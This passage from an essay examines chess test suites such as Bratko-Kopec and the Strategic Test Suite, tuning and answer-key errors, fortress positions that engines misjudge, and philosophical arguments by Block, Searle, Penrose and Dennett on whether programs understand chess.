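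*how much knowledge do you need* (2007), written by the programmer of a home-made program, reports a more direct test. The program could search well, but its chess knowledge covered only the values of the pieces and which squares were good for which pieces, not pawn structure, open files or king safety. At two seconds per position it scored 16 out of 24, solving nine tactical positions and seven levers. Only one of Marsland's 21 programs had solved more levers. The home-made program's bias was 12 × (9 − 7) / 16 = 1.5, lower than that of any program in Benn and Kopec's table, so by their measure it depended least on tactics.

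The programmer suggested that the ability to calculate five or six moves deep might replace deep knowledge. That may be part of the explanation, but the test's answers also follow a pattern that can help a program. In the list of positions in Chessprogramming wiki's *Bratko-Kopec Test*, the accepted answer is a pawn move in all twelve lever positions and a piece move in all twelve tactical ones, though one tactical position also accepts a lever. Six of the twelve levers advance the pawn on the f-file. A program whose table of good squares rewards advanced pawns near the center will therefore find some of these moves for a reason that has little to do with levers. Kopec and Terrie make a similar point about a position in which Black pushes a pawn to f5, writing that programs can choose the move "without knowing about levers" because it gains space, frees the pieces and attacks the center.

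Paired positions, which look similar but have different correct moves, would have made this harder. An experimenter could build one pair from Kopec and Terrie's notes on a 1954 game between Byrne and Kotov. White's right move is to push the f-pawn two squares, which gains space. They add that the push would be poor if Black's knights could easily reach e5, because White's e-pawn would then be weak. The experimenter could move a black knight to a square from which it reaches e5 and see whether the program still pushes the pawn. One of the 24 positions has a tempting f-pawn push that earns no credit, but the set has no systematic pairs.

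The lever half is not a pure test of knowledge in people either. Some human subjects said they could guess the "characteristic" move in a position but could not calculate its consequences, and so would probably not have played it in a game. They could match the answer key by recognizing the theme. Some students of Bobby Fischer's games also recognized one of the tactical positions, in which Fischer had captured a pawn with his queen in 1970. Kopec and Terrie defend keeping that position because they consider a player's education part of the player's ability. This is reasonable for measuring strength, but a player who remembers the move does not need to find it.

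### Luck, tuning and a doubtful answer

Marsland's suspicion of luck is most plausible for a pawn push to f6 in a position from the opening. Only Awit'83 found it, an old program with what he called a checkered career. He was more impressed by Mephisto, the only program to solve both of two difficult lever positions. Fourteen programs solved neither, and he thought Mephisto's success suggested that it might have special pawn knowledge. But three of the 21 programs solved one position and five solved the other. If those solutions were distributed at random, the expected number of programs solving both would be 21 × 3/21 × 5/21, or about 0.7, so one program solving both is about what chance would produce.

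Tuning is a more serious rival explanation for the rise in scores. Benn and Kopec suggested it themselves, writing that programs had become better since 1982 but that programmers had also trained them on the 24 positions. Kopec and Terrie confirm that many did. Some of this work gave programs better general rules for pawn play, as Marsland thought, but adjusting the weights to fit the 24 positions would also raise the score.

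New lever positions would show the difference. A program with a good general rule should do about as well on levers its programmer has never seen, while one with adjusted weights should do worse. Kopec had written more sets of positions by the time of the retest, but he and Benn gave the six programs only the old 24.

Computer analysis later found a flaw in one of the key's answers, the pawn push to f5 that programs could choose without knowing about levers. The move had been accepted as correct for more than 25 years. After the pawns are exchanged, White can ignore a knight and bring the queen to d3, and the threat next to Black's king leaves Black struggling. Kopec and Terrie kept the old answer because they regard the test as partly a historical document. Ten of the programs in Marsland's data got a point for this move. A program that avoided the push because it found the queen move would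 have missed that point, even though its choice was better than the key's.

### Predicting strength

Benn and Kopec had a good reply to many of these complaints. Four of their six programs also had ratings on the Swedish list, and the test ranked them in the same order as the games did, with a tiny fraction of the effort. They called the test a "quick-and-dirty" estimate of a program's strength. It overrated the four programs by 173 to 262 points, but Benn and Kopec proposed to correct this by adjusting the conversion table.

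This agreement is some evidence that the test predicts strength, but weaker evidence than it appears. The test tied Zarkov and CM3000, so two of the 24 possible orders of the four programs would have agreed with it, and a worthless test would agree by chance one time in twelve.

The two halves of the test also gave opposite results. On tactics, M.Chess scored 12, Zarkov 10, and CM3000 and Excel 8 each, which matches the order of their game ratings on the Swedish list. On levers, M.Chess and Zarkov scored 3 each, Excel 4.25 and CM3000 5. The two strongest programs had the lowest lever scores, so the test's agreement with the list came entirely from the tactical half. With only four programs, this could be chance. Still, that agreement is the best argument that the test measures strength, and it gives no support to the claim that the lever half measures useful knowledge.

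A test can predict strength without measuring knowledge because faster search improves both test scores and game results. A test by the Danish tester Jens Nielsen estimated a program's Swedish rating from its answers and solution times. Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, note that he gave a program up to 40 extra points for having a large library of stored openings. This bonus makes sense for predicting results, since such a library helps a program win games, but it is unrelated to whether the program understands a position. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 80 points over 46 computers. For Deep Thought, which was far stronger than most of the others, the estimate was 379 points too low.

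The Bratko-Kopec test had similar trouble with the strongest programs. In Marsland's data, Deep Thought, the first program to beat a grandmaster under tournament conditions, scored 17. Awit'83 scored 16 and solved one more lever position than Deep Thought. Belle's 1981 score of 18.25 would have ranked second among the 21 programs of 1989, although Marsland had no doubt that programs with comparable scores were by then stronger than Belle.

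Even in the original experiment, programs outscored strong human players who would probably have beaten them in a real game. Kopec and Terrie attribute this partly to the time limit, because a master in a real game may spend twenty minutes on a critical move and play the next few immediately. Bratko's explanation was that a program might find the right move in each of several positions from the same game, but the moves could belong to different plans and be useless together. A person who follows one plan with slightly worse moves could then do better. If Bratko was right, an agreement rate on separate positions doesn't measure the ability to follow a plan, which most people would count as part of understanding a game.

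### Larger collections

Programmers already had a larger set of tactical problems, the 300 positions in Fred Reinfeld's book *Win at Chess* (1945). Deep Thought solved 297 of the 299 that its makers counted, and some people concluded that the set had become too easy for the best computers. Deep Thought achieved this with singular extensions, a method that searches further along a line whenever one move in it is much better than every alternative. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) stress that the technique needs no knowledge specific to chess. The score therefore doesn't show that Deep Thought knew the tactical patterns a human student would need.

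Lang and Smith thought that 24 positions were too few, and that *Win at Chess* tested little besides sharp tactics. They used an optical scanner to copy diagrams from chess books and collected 5,551 positions from about 25 sources. Around 2,500 of these test tactics and 800 test positional play. Most of the rest are endgames, including some fortresses, in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defence.

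In some test positions, the program passes by avoiding a plausible mistake. This is a good idea in principle, since someone who understands a rule should know when it doesn't apply. But in a position with 32 legal moves, a program that moves at random will avoid the mistake 31 times out of 32. Such positions are informative only if a program that doesn't know when the rule fails would be likely to make the mistake.

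Lang and Smith's most useful contribution to separating search from knowledge was an experiment with the free program Gnuchess. They gave it one minute per position, then fifteen minutes per position on some of the same sets. Its evaluation function stayed the same, so any gain had to come from search.

| Set | Positions | Solved in 1 minute | Solved in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard combinations | 50 | 8 | 14 |
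| Hard positional play | 33 | 6 | 8 |
| Find the plan | 48 | 15 | 14 |
| Practical endings | 63 | 27 | 31 |

Lang and Smith summarize this as an improvement of 75 percent on tactics and only 3.5 percent on the other three sets. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is relative to the earlier score and the second is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the gain on the other sets is 10 percent, from 48 positions to 53. The contrast is still large, and it is larger without the endings. On the 81 positions about positional play and planning, fifteen times as much search produced one more correct answer.

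In 1993, more search helped on some positions and hardly helped on others. Lang and Smith linked this to Berliner's suspicion that chess programs would eventually see enough tactics, after which only more knowledge would make them much stronger. But if each additional ply multiplies the work by six, fifteen times as much computing adds only about a ply and a half of depth. Lang and Smith also pointed out that a sufficiently deep search with a naive evaluation function should solve even positional problems.

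Experts disagreed about how far deeper search could improve chess programs. According to Regan, Berliner and his colleagues concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world championship chess in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's designers expected a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts.

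Berliner, Kopec and Ed Northam meanwhile tried to organize a test around knowledge. They drew up a taxonomy of about 82 chess concepts and planned roughly 500 positions to test them. The results could have been used to see which concepts a program handled well, much as Berliner had hoped to do with his seven categories of backgammon problems. According to Lang and Smith, the three produced only about 20 positions before giving up, apparently because they set such high standards of accuracy. Kopec later wrote that people could perhaps never complete such a taxonomy by hand.

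Even 500 positions would have provided about six per concept. That is enough to suggest a weakness, but a program that got all six right could easily have found some of the moves by search or luck.

### Modern engines and the Strategic Test Suite

Around 2008 Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began publishing the Strategic Test Suite, which comes closer than any earlier set to what the taxonomy's designers had wanted. jomega explains in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)* that the suite has 1,500 positions in 15 themes of 100 each, such as knight outposts, center control and king activity. The best move earns 10 points, and up to three alternatives earn fewer. In one position, a rook capture earns 10 points, another rook capture 9, and two knight moves 7 and 2.

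The graded key addresses a weakness of the Bratko-Kopec test, in which a good second-best move earned nothing unless the player also listed the keyed move. Tuning is still a problem, however. The site rebel13.nl, run by a chess programmer, describes the suite as made for tuning engines, particularly their evaluation functions.

Jomega, a blogger on the chess site Lichess, ran three strong engines on the suite, giving them well under a tenth of a second per position. Stockfish 14 scored 84.7 percent, Komodo 81.4 percent and Leela Chess Zero 61.8 percent. The suite's formula converted these scores into ratings of 3530, 3382 and 2507. Leela's rating is far too low as a measure of strength, since rebel13.nl lists Leela and Stockfish as the strongest engines of 2022. Leela relies on a large neural network that is slow to run, so its low score may be mostly due to the time limit.

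With three seconds per position, Stockfish missed the listed best move in 220 positions and earned no points in 67. It is unclear how many of these were Stockfish's errors, because the strongest engines of 2008 set the scores, and rebel13.nl rates the top engines of 2022 about 500 points above them. Lang and Smith guessed that 2 to 3 percent of their own questions were faulty, and argued that this hardly mattered as long as no program could score 80 percent. Stockfish scores above 80 percent on the Strategic Test Suite, so errors in the answer key could account for many of the points it loses.

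In 2022 programmers gave the suite a new key, set by Stockfish 15. A user of the forum thread *STS re-re-re-re-re-visited* (Corbit, 2022) then ran a number of engines with different amounts of time per position. Three of them show the range of results:

| Engine | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14.1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 87.6% |
| Toga 4 | 50.7% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
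| Slow64 | 27.5% | 29.2% | 30.3% |

Stockfish's evaluation function was the same in every column, so search alone added 26 percentage points on a suite meant to test strategy. More search doesn't help every program equally. Slow64 gained less than three points from a hundred times as much time, and Toga with one second scored below Stockfish with a tenth of a second. How much a program gains from search depends on how it evaluates the positions it reaches and which lines it searches.

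The new answer key makes these numbers harder to interpret. Stockfish 15 chose the answers after searching each position for 15 seconds on four processor threads. The suite therefore now largely measures how quickly an engine finds the move that Stockfish 15, a close relative of Stockfish 14.1, prefers after a longer search. Under such a key, scores would be expected to rise with search time whatever the positions are about. Recent versions of Stockfish score between 92 and 97 percent in results reported in the same discussion thread, so the suite can do little to distinguish strong engines.

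Testers now use harder sets, on which the best engines still differ. Uski's *Reckless 0.10.0 in test suites* reports that the engine Reckless solved 240 of 300 difficult positions, while Stockfish 18 solved 208. Another forum member objected that the set could not be measuring what wins games, because Reckless was not leading the main championship for chess engines.

According to ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* (2016), the Bratko-Kopec test has lost its significance. The six positions the article lists as hardest for computers are all levers, but one of them is the push to f5 with the doubtful answer. Regan says that modern engines solve the tactical half instantly. He also tried Stockfish 8 on the position Kopec considered the hardest of the 24, in which Black's bishop captures a pawn. Stockfish settled on the capture only at a nominal depth of 26 plies, though this took under 20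 seconds on an old computer. Regan classes the position as strategic, while Marsland's table lists it as tactical. Eleven of the 1989 programs had chosen the same capture after much less search, and some of them may have chosen it for a simpler reason than the one Stockfish eventually found.

An engine can choose the right move, switch to another and then return to it as it searches deeper. In one position from the Strategic Test Suite, where the listed best move brings the queen to f4, jomega found that Stockfish 14 chooses the listed move at depth 15, a different one at depth 22, and the listed move again at depth 24. Whether the position counts toward Stockfish's agreement rate therefore depends on when the tester stops the search.

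## Does a move found by search count as understood?

An engine reports a score with its move, and the score shows roughly what its calculations found. When the move is right but the score is badly wrong, the engine probably did not choose the move for the reason an expert would give. Testers have collected such positions for decades, and philosophers have used a few to argue that no program understands chess.

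### Right moves with wrong scores

Many of these positions are fortresses, which the stronger side can't break down. *Chess Tests* (Albillo, 1998) gives results for two of them. In a 1929 study by G. Zajodiakin, White can't stop a black pawn from becoming a queen, but can shut the black king in a corner with a bishop and a pawn. A queen can't force checkmate without its king's help, so the game is a draw. All eleven programs and versions tested chose the right first move, a pawn check, and would have received full credit under an answer key. But none of them scored the position as a draw, and their recorded scores had White losing by 4.8 to 7.3 pawns.

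Albillo thought the programs chose the check only because it delays the new queen a little, and their later play supports this. When Crafty 12.7 had to play the position out, it put its bishop on the wrong square on the second move, never built the fortress, and ended up facing a forced mate.

A study by V. Chekhover from 1952 has the same solution in a different setting. White again can't stop the pawn and must lock up the black king, this time by offering the bishop. If the king takes it, White gains the time to stop the pawn. All five programs chose a different move, which loses. Four of them had also tried the earlier study:

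| Program | Score in the 1929 study (right move) | Score in the 1952 study (wrong move) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess Genius 1.0 | −5.54 | −6.06 |
| Chess Genius 5.0 | −6.15 | −6.57 |
| Rebel Decade 2.0 | −4.92 | −5.12 |
| Crafty 12.7 | −4.87 | −5.29 |

The scores look much the same whether the move draws or loses. More search didn't help. Crafty 12.9 scored the 1952 study at −5.33 in under a second and at −5.29 after nearly 27 hours, and chose the same losing move both times. A player who understood why White draws in the first study would have good reason to look for the same idea in the second. Two positions are a small sample, and the second solution is harder to spot because it gives away a piece, but these results are what we would expect if the programs matched the first answer without understanding why White draws.

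A wrong score doesn't always produce a wrong move, because a program only has to rank its moves correctly. If it scores every position five pawns too low, it still picks the same move. But if the error differs between moves, it can pick the wrong one. For example, if it scores a fortress at −5 when the true value is 0, and scores a lost line at −4, it will choose the lost line.

Searching deeper would not completely solve this problem. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a program that could search 100 plies from a fortress would discover that it was a draw. But as Albillo points out, a fortress may also appear at the end of a search, where the program must rely on its evaluation function. The side with more material may then give up a real win to reach the fortress.

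Sometimes a program plays very well despite scoring the position wrongly. *Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) describes a 1979 game between the program CHESS 4.8 and David Levy, a former Scottish champion. At the end, Levy had a queen against a single pawn about to promote. Chess theorists had known for over a century that such an ending is a draw, but the program scored itself nine pawns behind. It still held the draw by letting Levy's queen take the pawn only when the capture would stalemate the program's king in the corner.

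CHESS 4.8 did not have the general rule, but whenever it mattered, its search probably found the stalemate that makes the defence work. Its score for the ending as a whole was wrong, but its reasons for the individual moves may have been quite good. A wrong score is therefore a sign that the program may have missed what matters in the position, but its next few moves are a better test of whether it did.

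### Walls of pawns

Deep Thought solved nearly all the *Win at Chess* problems, but *Penrose's Triangles*, a review of a book by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, mentions two much simpler problems that the machine failed and even mediocre players solve easily. In one of them, the pawns form a wall across the board, and White, far behind in material, can capture a rook with a pawn. *Computer Judgment* (Whittington, 1995) quotes a newsgroup message saying that, by Penrose's account, Deep Thought took the rook and lost. A beginner would have drawn by moving the king around behind the wall.

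Hartston (1996) explains in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* that the capture in such a position opens the wall, and Black eventually breaks through. He says most programs capture anyway, since it is better to be one rook behind than two. This time the wrong assessment leads to the wrong move, so an ordinary answer key would catch it. The failure is good evidence that Deep Thought had no functional understanding of this kind of position, but poor evidence about programs in general, because Deep Thought's designers built it to win real games, where such walls hardly ever occur.

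Hartston's more interesting suggestion is to change the position slightly. He replaces one pawn in White's wall with a bishop, which can also capture the rook, and again the capture loses. Some programs already had a special rule for completely blocked pawns, but it doesn't apply here because the structure is no longer made only of pawns. Hartston expects anyone who has seen the first position to have little difficulty with the second, though he reports no trials with people or programs. The design is still a good test of functional understanding, because a programmer who has patched one position has not necessarily given the program the reason behind it.

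In 2017 the Penrose Institute published another blocked position, which it said people could solve and computers could not. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn. Friedel (2017) reports in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* that the engine Fritz 13 scored Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and that Houdini put the lead at 24.91 after searching 34 plies. But Black can move only the bishops, and all three are confined to the dark squares. White draws by moving the king around, mostly on the light squares, and leaving the blocked pieces alone.

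Friedel found the experiment unconvincing, because any engine playing White will do exactly that. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes a later explanation in which Penrose maintains that Fritz and Stockfish do not understand the position, but grants that they "played correctly and achieved a draw". An agreement rate would not have revealed what he was trying to show, because the engines' scores were enormously wrong for every king move alike.

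The wrong scores could hurt Black. Some programs set to a low skill level played on instead of repeating the position, gave up their bishops one by one, and let White's pawn through to become a queen. A strong engine with the same wrong score avoided this, presumably because its search found the danger to its king in time.

Friedel also took bishops off the board. Fritz found the draw in seconds with two bishops gone, but not in a reasonable time with only one gone. The wall and the reason for the draw are the same in all three positions, so Fritz's result must have depended on something else, most likely how many bishop moves it had to search.

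Friedel suggests a 1912 study by W. Rudolph as a better test. White is about eight pawns behind and draws by giving up a bishop and then closing the position with a series of pawn moves. Here White has to prefer this fortress to moves that leave more material on the board, and Friedel says that engines choose wrongly and lose.

A computer can be programmed to recognize a wall. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion among chess programmers, one participant notes that a simple check of which piece blocks which would show that only the bishops can ever move. That leaves three bishops against a king, and a program could work out every such position in about a tenth of a second. But programmers have little reason to add the check. Friedel doubted that it would gain a single point of playing strength, because completely locked positions don't arise in normal games.

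### A network that recognizes a fortress

A neural network can also recognize a fortress without search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network that gives a probability for each legal move in a position, along with the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. They tested it without search on a position from a game in which Leela Chess Zero had built a fortress against Stockfish. Only one move, a king move to g7, holds the draw. The network gave that move a probability of 92.8 percent and put the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored its own side seven pawns ahead. The game ended in a draw, although Stockfish's score stayed above three for more than 100 moves, and Monroe and Chalmers estimate that a score of three normally means a winning chance of over 99 percent.

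This reverses the usual case, because the move and the assessment are both right and ordinary search can't be responsible for either. Researchers have, however, looked for look-ahead inside networks of this family. Search was also used in training, because the network learned from 500 million games that an earlier network played against itself, examining about 600 positions per move. It did not learn from human games, so it is also unlikely to be imitating human experts.

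One fortress that the researchers picked themselves doesn't show how often the network would recognize others. Their pair of related positions is better evidence. In the first, Black can trap a white rook by pushing a pawn to b4, and the network ranks this move first, at 37 percent. In the second, White's pawn on b2 is gone and the trap no longer works. The network gives the push under 5 percent and rates a rook move higher. Its estimate of Black's winning chances falls from 40 percent to 17, even though White has one pawn fewer. Functional understanding of the trap predicts this change, but a rule that favors material or advanced pawns would not have produced it.

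### Block's lookup machine

Even a very long run of right answers might not settle whether a program understands. The philosopher Ned Block argues this in general terms in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block points out that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. He imagines a large team that writes down every such conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, and stores them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person's next sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far, and so on. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so by the definition it is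 intelligent. But it only looks things up, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The credit for the clever replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

He also gives a chess example, in which Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves in the game against the other. Both games are then the same, so Jones scores exactly one point out of two. Every move Jones makes is a grandmaster's choice, so he would agree perfectly with an answer key made from those choices.

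Chess also has a real lookup machine, though a small one. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had a machine work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move in each, so his program only had to look up its move. Nobody thought of those moves in advance, so they don't echo human intelligence as Jones's do. Still, the finished program picks a move because the table lists it for that position, without using the features that make the move right. It therefore has no functional understanding of the ending, although it never makes a mistake there. The table covers only this ending, so the program can't choose a move if a pawn is added to the board.

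Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. The extra pawn exposes a similar fault in the behavior of Thompson's table. Such a fault is harder to expose in Block's machine, because he stipulates that its table covers every case within the time limit.

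The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At 100 sentences per hour, that makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. The reply succeeds against the definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal when we ask about an actual program. Monroe and Chalmers's network was trained on about 15 billion examples, or about 60 for each of its 243 million adjustable numbers. It can't have stored a separate answer for each example, and stored answers wouldn't cover new positions.

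Block's argument leaves open whether a move found by search counts as understood. He holds that a machine built by people can have intelligence of its own, and he imagines Martians who are intelligent although they think quite differently from people. An engine that works out a line nobody has seen before is not repeating a stored answer. Block also considers that AI researchers might exclude his machine by amending the definition to require that an intelligent system avert an exponential explosion of search. He replies that this would concede his point about inner processes, and that human thought may not avoid the explosion either, but only delay it for long enough. A condition strict enough to disqualify every engine that searches might therefore disqualify people too.

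This argument is about thought and reason more than awareness. If behavior can't prove intelligence, it can hardly prove consciousness, but we can't tell from the argument which processes would.

### Searle's chess room

John Searle applied a broader argument to chess in 1999, in a review for The New York Review of Books of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle describes a man who doesn't know chess and sits in a locked room. People pass in symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes other symbols out. With a good enough rule book he wins his games, and people outside say that he understands chess, though he doesn't. Searle reasons that if the man can't understand chess just by carrying out the program, no computer can either. Alan Turing had already described a "paper machine" for chess in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia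 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a person could operate it without knowing the game.

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second and scored the resulting positions on about 8,000 factors, according to its makers. Searle argues that this doesn't show understanding, because the machine's symbols mean something only to the people who use it and could equally represent baseball plays or dance steps.

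Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that the man in Searle's room is only one component, like a processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Kurzweil wrote that he understands English even though none of his neurons does. He also objected that the man would need millions of years. This second objection is fair but limited. At one position per minute, a man would need about 380 years to do by hand what Deep Blue did in a second, so intuitions about such a man are weak evidence. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino give a quantitative argument that, for a similar reason, Searle's story is irrelevant to Turing's conversational test, but they allow that an equivalent story does apply to a chess ending.

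Searle answered that size doesn't matter, because the man has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither does the whole system. The main dispute is whether the claim about the system follows from the claim about the man, and the story alone doesn't settle it.

Searle's argument doesn't help much in judging functional understanding. The rule book could contain Thompson's table, a deep search that counts only pieces, or a network that detects trapped rooks, and Searle would say the same about each. But these programs choose their moves in different ways, and experiments can tell them apart. The remark about baseball also overlooks how closely a chess program's symbols fit chess. The symbols change in the same way as the pieces on a board when players follow the rules, and baseball has no such structure.

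Searle has a better case on conscious understanding. He writes that a simulated stomach doesn't digest a pizza, and a simulated conscious brain need not be conscious. He accepts that artificial hardware could produce consciousness if it had the brain's causal powers, but he denies that running a program is enough. He could be wrong, but neither a higher agreement rate nor a program that scored every fortress correctly would show that he is.

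### Penrose and Dreyfus on insight

Penrose goes further and holds that no computation could even do what human understanding does. He bases this on Gödel's theorem, as David Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statement. Suppose a mathematician's methods amounted to such a set of rules, and the mathematician knew them to be sound. The mathematician could then write down the unprovable statement and see that it is true, even though the rules can't prove it. Penrose concludes that the mathematician's methods can't be such a set of rules. A common reply is that people might follow such rules without knowing exactly what they are or being able to tell that they are sound, in which case the contradiction never arises.

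A review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* in Plus mentions the computer that failed to appreciate a barrier of pawns as an example of missing insight, but the example doesn't fit Penrose's argument. Chess is a finite game, so a computation that plays it perfectly exists in principle, and recognizing a fortress can't be beyond the reach of computation. Deep Thought's error reveals a gap in one evaluation function. Monroe and Chalmers's network is also a computation, and it evaluated its fortress correctly.

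Penrose attributes awareness and leaps of insight to quantum effects in the brain, according to another article in Plus. If he is right, an ordinary computer never consciously understands chess, even if it plays and scores every position perfectly. His chess positions can't test this view, because any result would be consistent with it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, distinguished intuition from calculation. He thought that beginners reason from rules, while experts see at once what to do. De Groot's experiments partly support this. His grandmasters intuitively thought of the bishop exchange that many weaker players missed, but they also calculated to see why it works.

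The distinction between intuition and calculation also doesn't separate people from machines. A network that picks a move without searching is closer in this respect to Dreyfus's expert than a grandmaster working through variations is. Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, objects instead that Dreyfus considers Deep Blue in isolation from the human ingenuity that went into building it. That work produced the thousands of factors in its scoring function, so even Deep Blue did not win by calculation alone. Dreyfus may still be right that human intuition involves a kind of experience no program has, but that is a claim about conscious understanding, and it doesn't follow from how a person or a program chooses a move.

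### Dennett's reply

Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue won with "brute number-crunching force". The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people who contrast this with human insight forget that brains must also find moves by some process. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), he calls Kasparov's brain "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of skipping unpromising lines. Dennett thinks that crediting Kasparov with insight explains nothing, since it means only that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him.

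Dennett admits that Kasparov's and Deep Blue's search trees differed dramatically in shape, but he still claims there is no evidence at all that their methods were very different. That claim is too strong. De Groot's players reported considering only a handful of first moves, and they recognized types of position. Their reports can't rule out a great deal of unconscious computation, as Dennett would point out, but they give no reason to think it consists of going through legal moves and replies.

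Dennett calls his broader position the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess program can't trace its calculations, but can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett holds that a system whose behavior people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals, in the only sense that matters. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Who beat Kasparov* objects, following Searle, that Deep Blue has only borrowed or "as-if" beliefs and that the genuine ones belong to its designers. Another contributor sees the disagreement as largely a difference in wording.

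Dennett's test is stricter than it sounds. The low-skill programs that played Black in the Penrose position refused a draw and squandered their bishops, and the best way to predict this is to say that they believed they were winning. That belief was false, so ascribing it to them amounts to saying that they misunderstood the position. Crafty's first move in the 1929 study might suggest that it knew how to build a fortress, but an observer who assumed this would have expected the right second move, which Crafty didn't play. If an observer applies the intentional stance over many moves and altered positions, it becomes a test of functional understanding much like the ones an experimenter would use.

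Dennett's intentional stance settles whether a program consciously understands only for people who already agree with him that there is nothing further to explain. We might successfully predict the moves of a program that has no experience at all, as Searle would say.

### When search finds the reason

In some positions, once the search has finished, there is nothing left to understand about the right move. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave two engines Plaskett's puzzle, a study by Gijs van Breukelen. James Plaskett showed it to grandmasters at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it, while walking in the park. White begins with a knight check and soon gives up more material. The reason for these moves becomes clear only at the end, many moves later.

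Stockfish 14 at first scored the position 2.84 pawns in Black's favor, and at depth 30 the right move, a knight check, was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it ranked that move first, with a score of 3.99 in White's favor. It also found a flaw in the original study, a king move that lets Black escape checkmate, though White still wins. Maharaj and colleagues then gave it a corrected version, with one black knight on a different square. Stockfish found a forced mate in 15 moves, at a nominal depth of 37.

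The two versions work as paired positions. Moving the knight removes Black's escape, and Stockfish's evaluation correctly changed from a winning advantage to a forced mate. The engine's choice depended on the same facts that make the knight check correct, though it didn't require any concept of what makes the study beautiful. This meets the standard for functional understanding of that move. It is a much better example than the 1929 study, where the programs chose the right move only because of the delay it caused.

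Search also depends on some judgment about where to look. Leela Chess Zero, which searches fewer positions and relies more on its network, missed the mate in the corrected version after 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5 percent of them on a knight capture that its network favored. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point. Leela's network misjudged the first move, but it then reduced the rest of the search to about one-ninetieth of the positions Stockfish needed.

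People understand many moves in the same way. Nobody can explain Alekhine's queen sacrifice at Zurich without showing that the rook gives mate if the pawn takes the queen, and a master who played it without seeing the mate would have been guessing. But a person who has worked through such a line may remember the idea and look for it in other games, whereas Stockfish will find it again only when a new search reaches it. Its functional understanding extends about as far as its search does, which is a long way in positions that end in mate and hardly any distance in a fortress. The length of the search doesn't show whether Stockfish is conscious of anything while it searches.

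### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, wanted a program to play correct moves and also to have reasons that people could follow. He called the opposite approach "hammer and tongs" and gave Thompson's table as an example. The table has four million entries, and a student who read all of them would still have to work out for himself how the queen wins.

Michie calls the range in which people can follow a program the human window. Thompson's program uses a huge memory and almost no calculation. A program that stored nothing and searched every position from the beginning would need little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. People can do neither, and instead remember a moderate number of patterns and calculate a little from them. They can follow a program only if it works in roughly the same range. Van Emden and Vellino take this as a hint about what a machine's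 representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human cognition.

Michie's demand for reasons that people can follow is too strict as a condition on functional understanding. Block's Martians might choose their moves for excellent reasons that no human could follow, and denying that they understood the game would be chauvinism. Intelligible reasons don't establish conscious understanding either, since the programmer may have typed them. The demand makes more sense for programs that people have to learn from or check. It also helps testers, who can compare the reason a program gives with what it does when that reason no longer applies.

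A program can partly meet the demand even if its search is far outside the window. Nobody could follow the hundreds of millions of positions that Stockfish examined in Plaskett's puzzle, but a club player can play through the mate's 15 moves on a board, try Black's alternatives, and see why the knight check works. In the fortress that Monroe and Chalmers studied, their network gave the better verdict, but its output was a list of probabilities, so someone who wanted to know why Black's king belongs on g7 would have to work that out from the board.

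## What does agreement measure once programs outplay the experts?

A tester can compare a program with experts using any collection of master games, which supplies thousands of positions, each with the move an expert chose. The program's task is then move prediction, which means choosing the move that a human player of a given strength would play, whether or not it is best. As long as experts play much better than the program, the expert's move is usually a good substitute for the best one. Once the program plays better than the experts, it can lose points for choosing a better move than the expert did.

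### Ranking the book move

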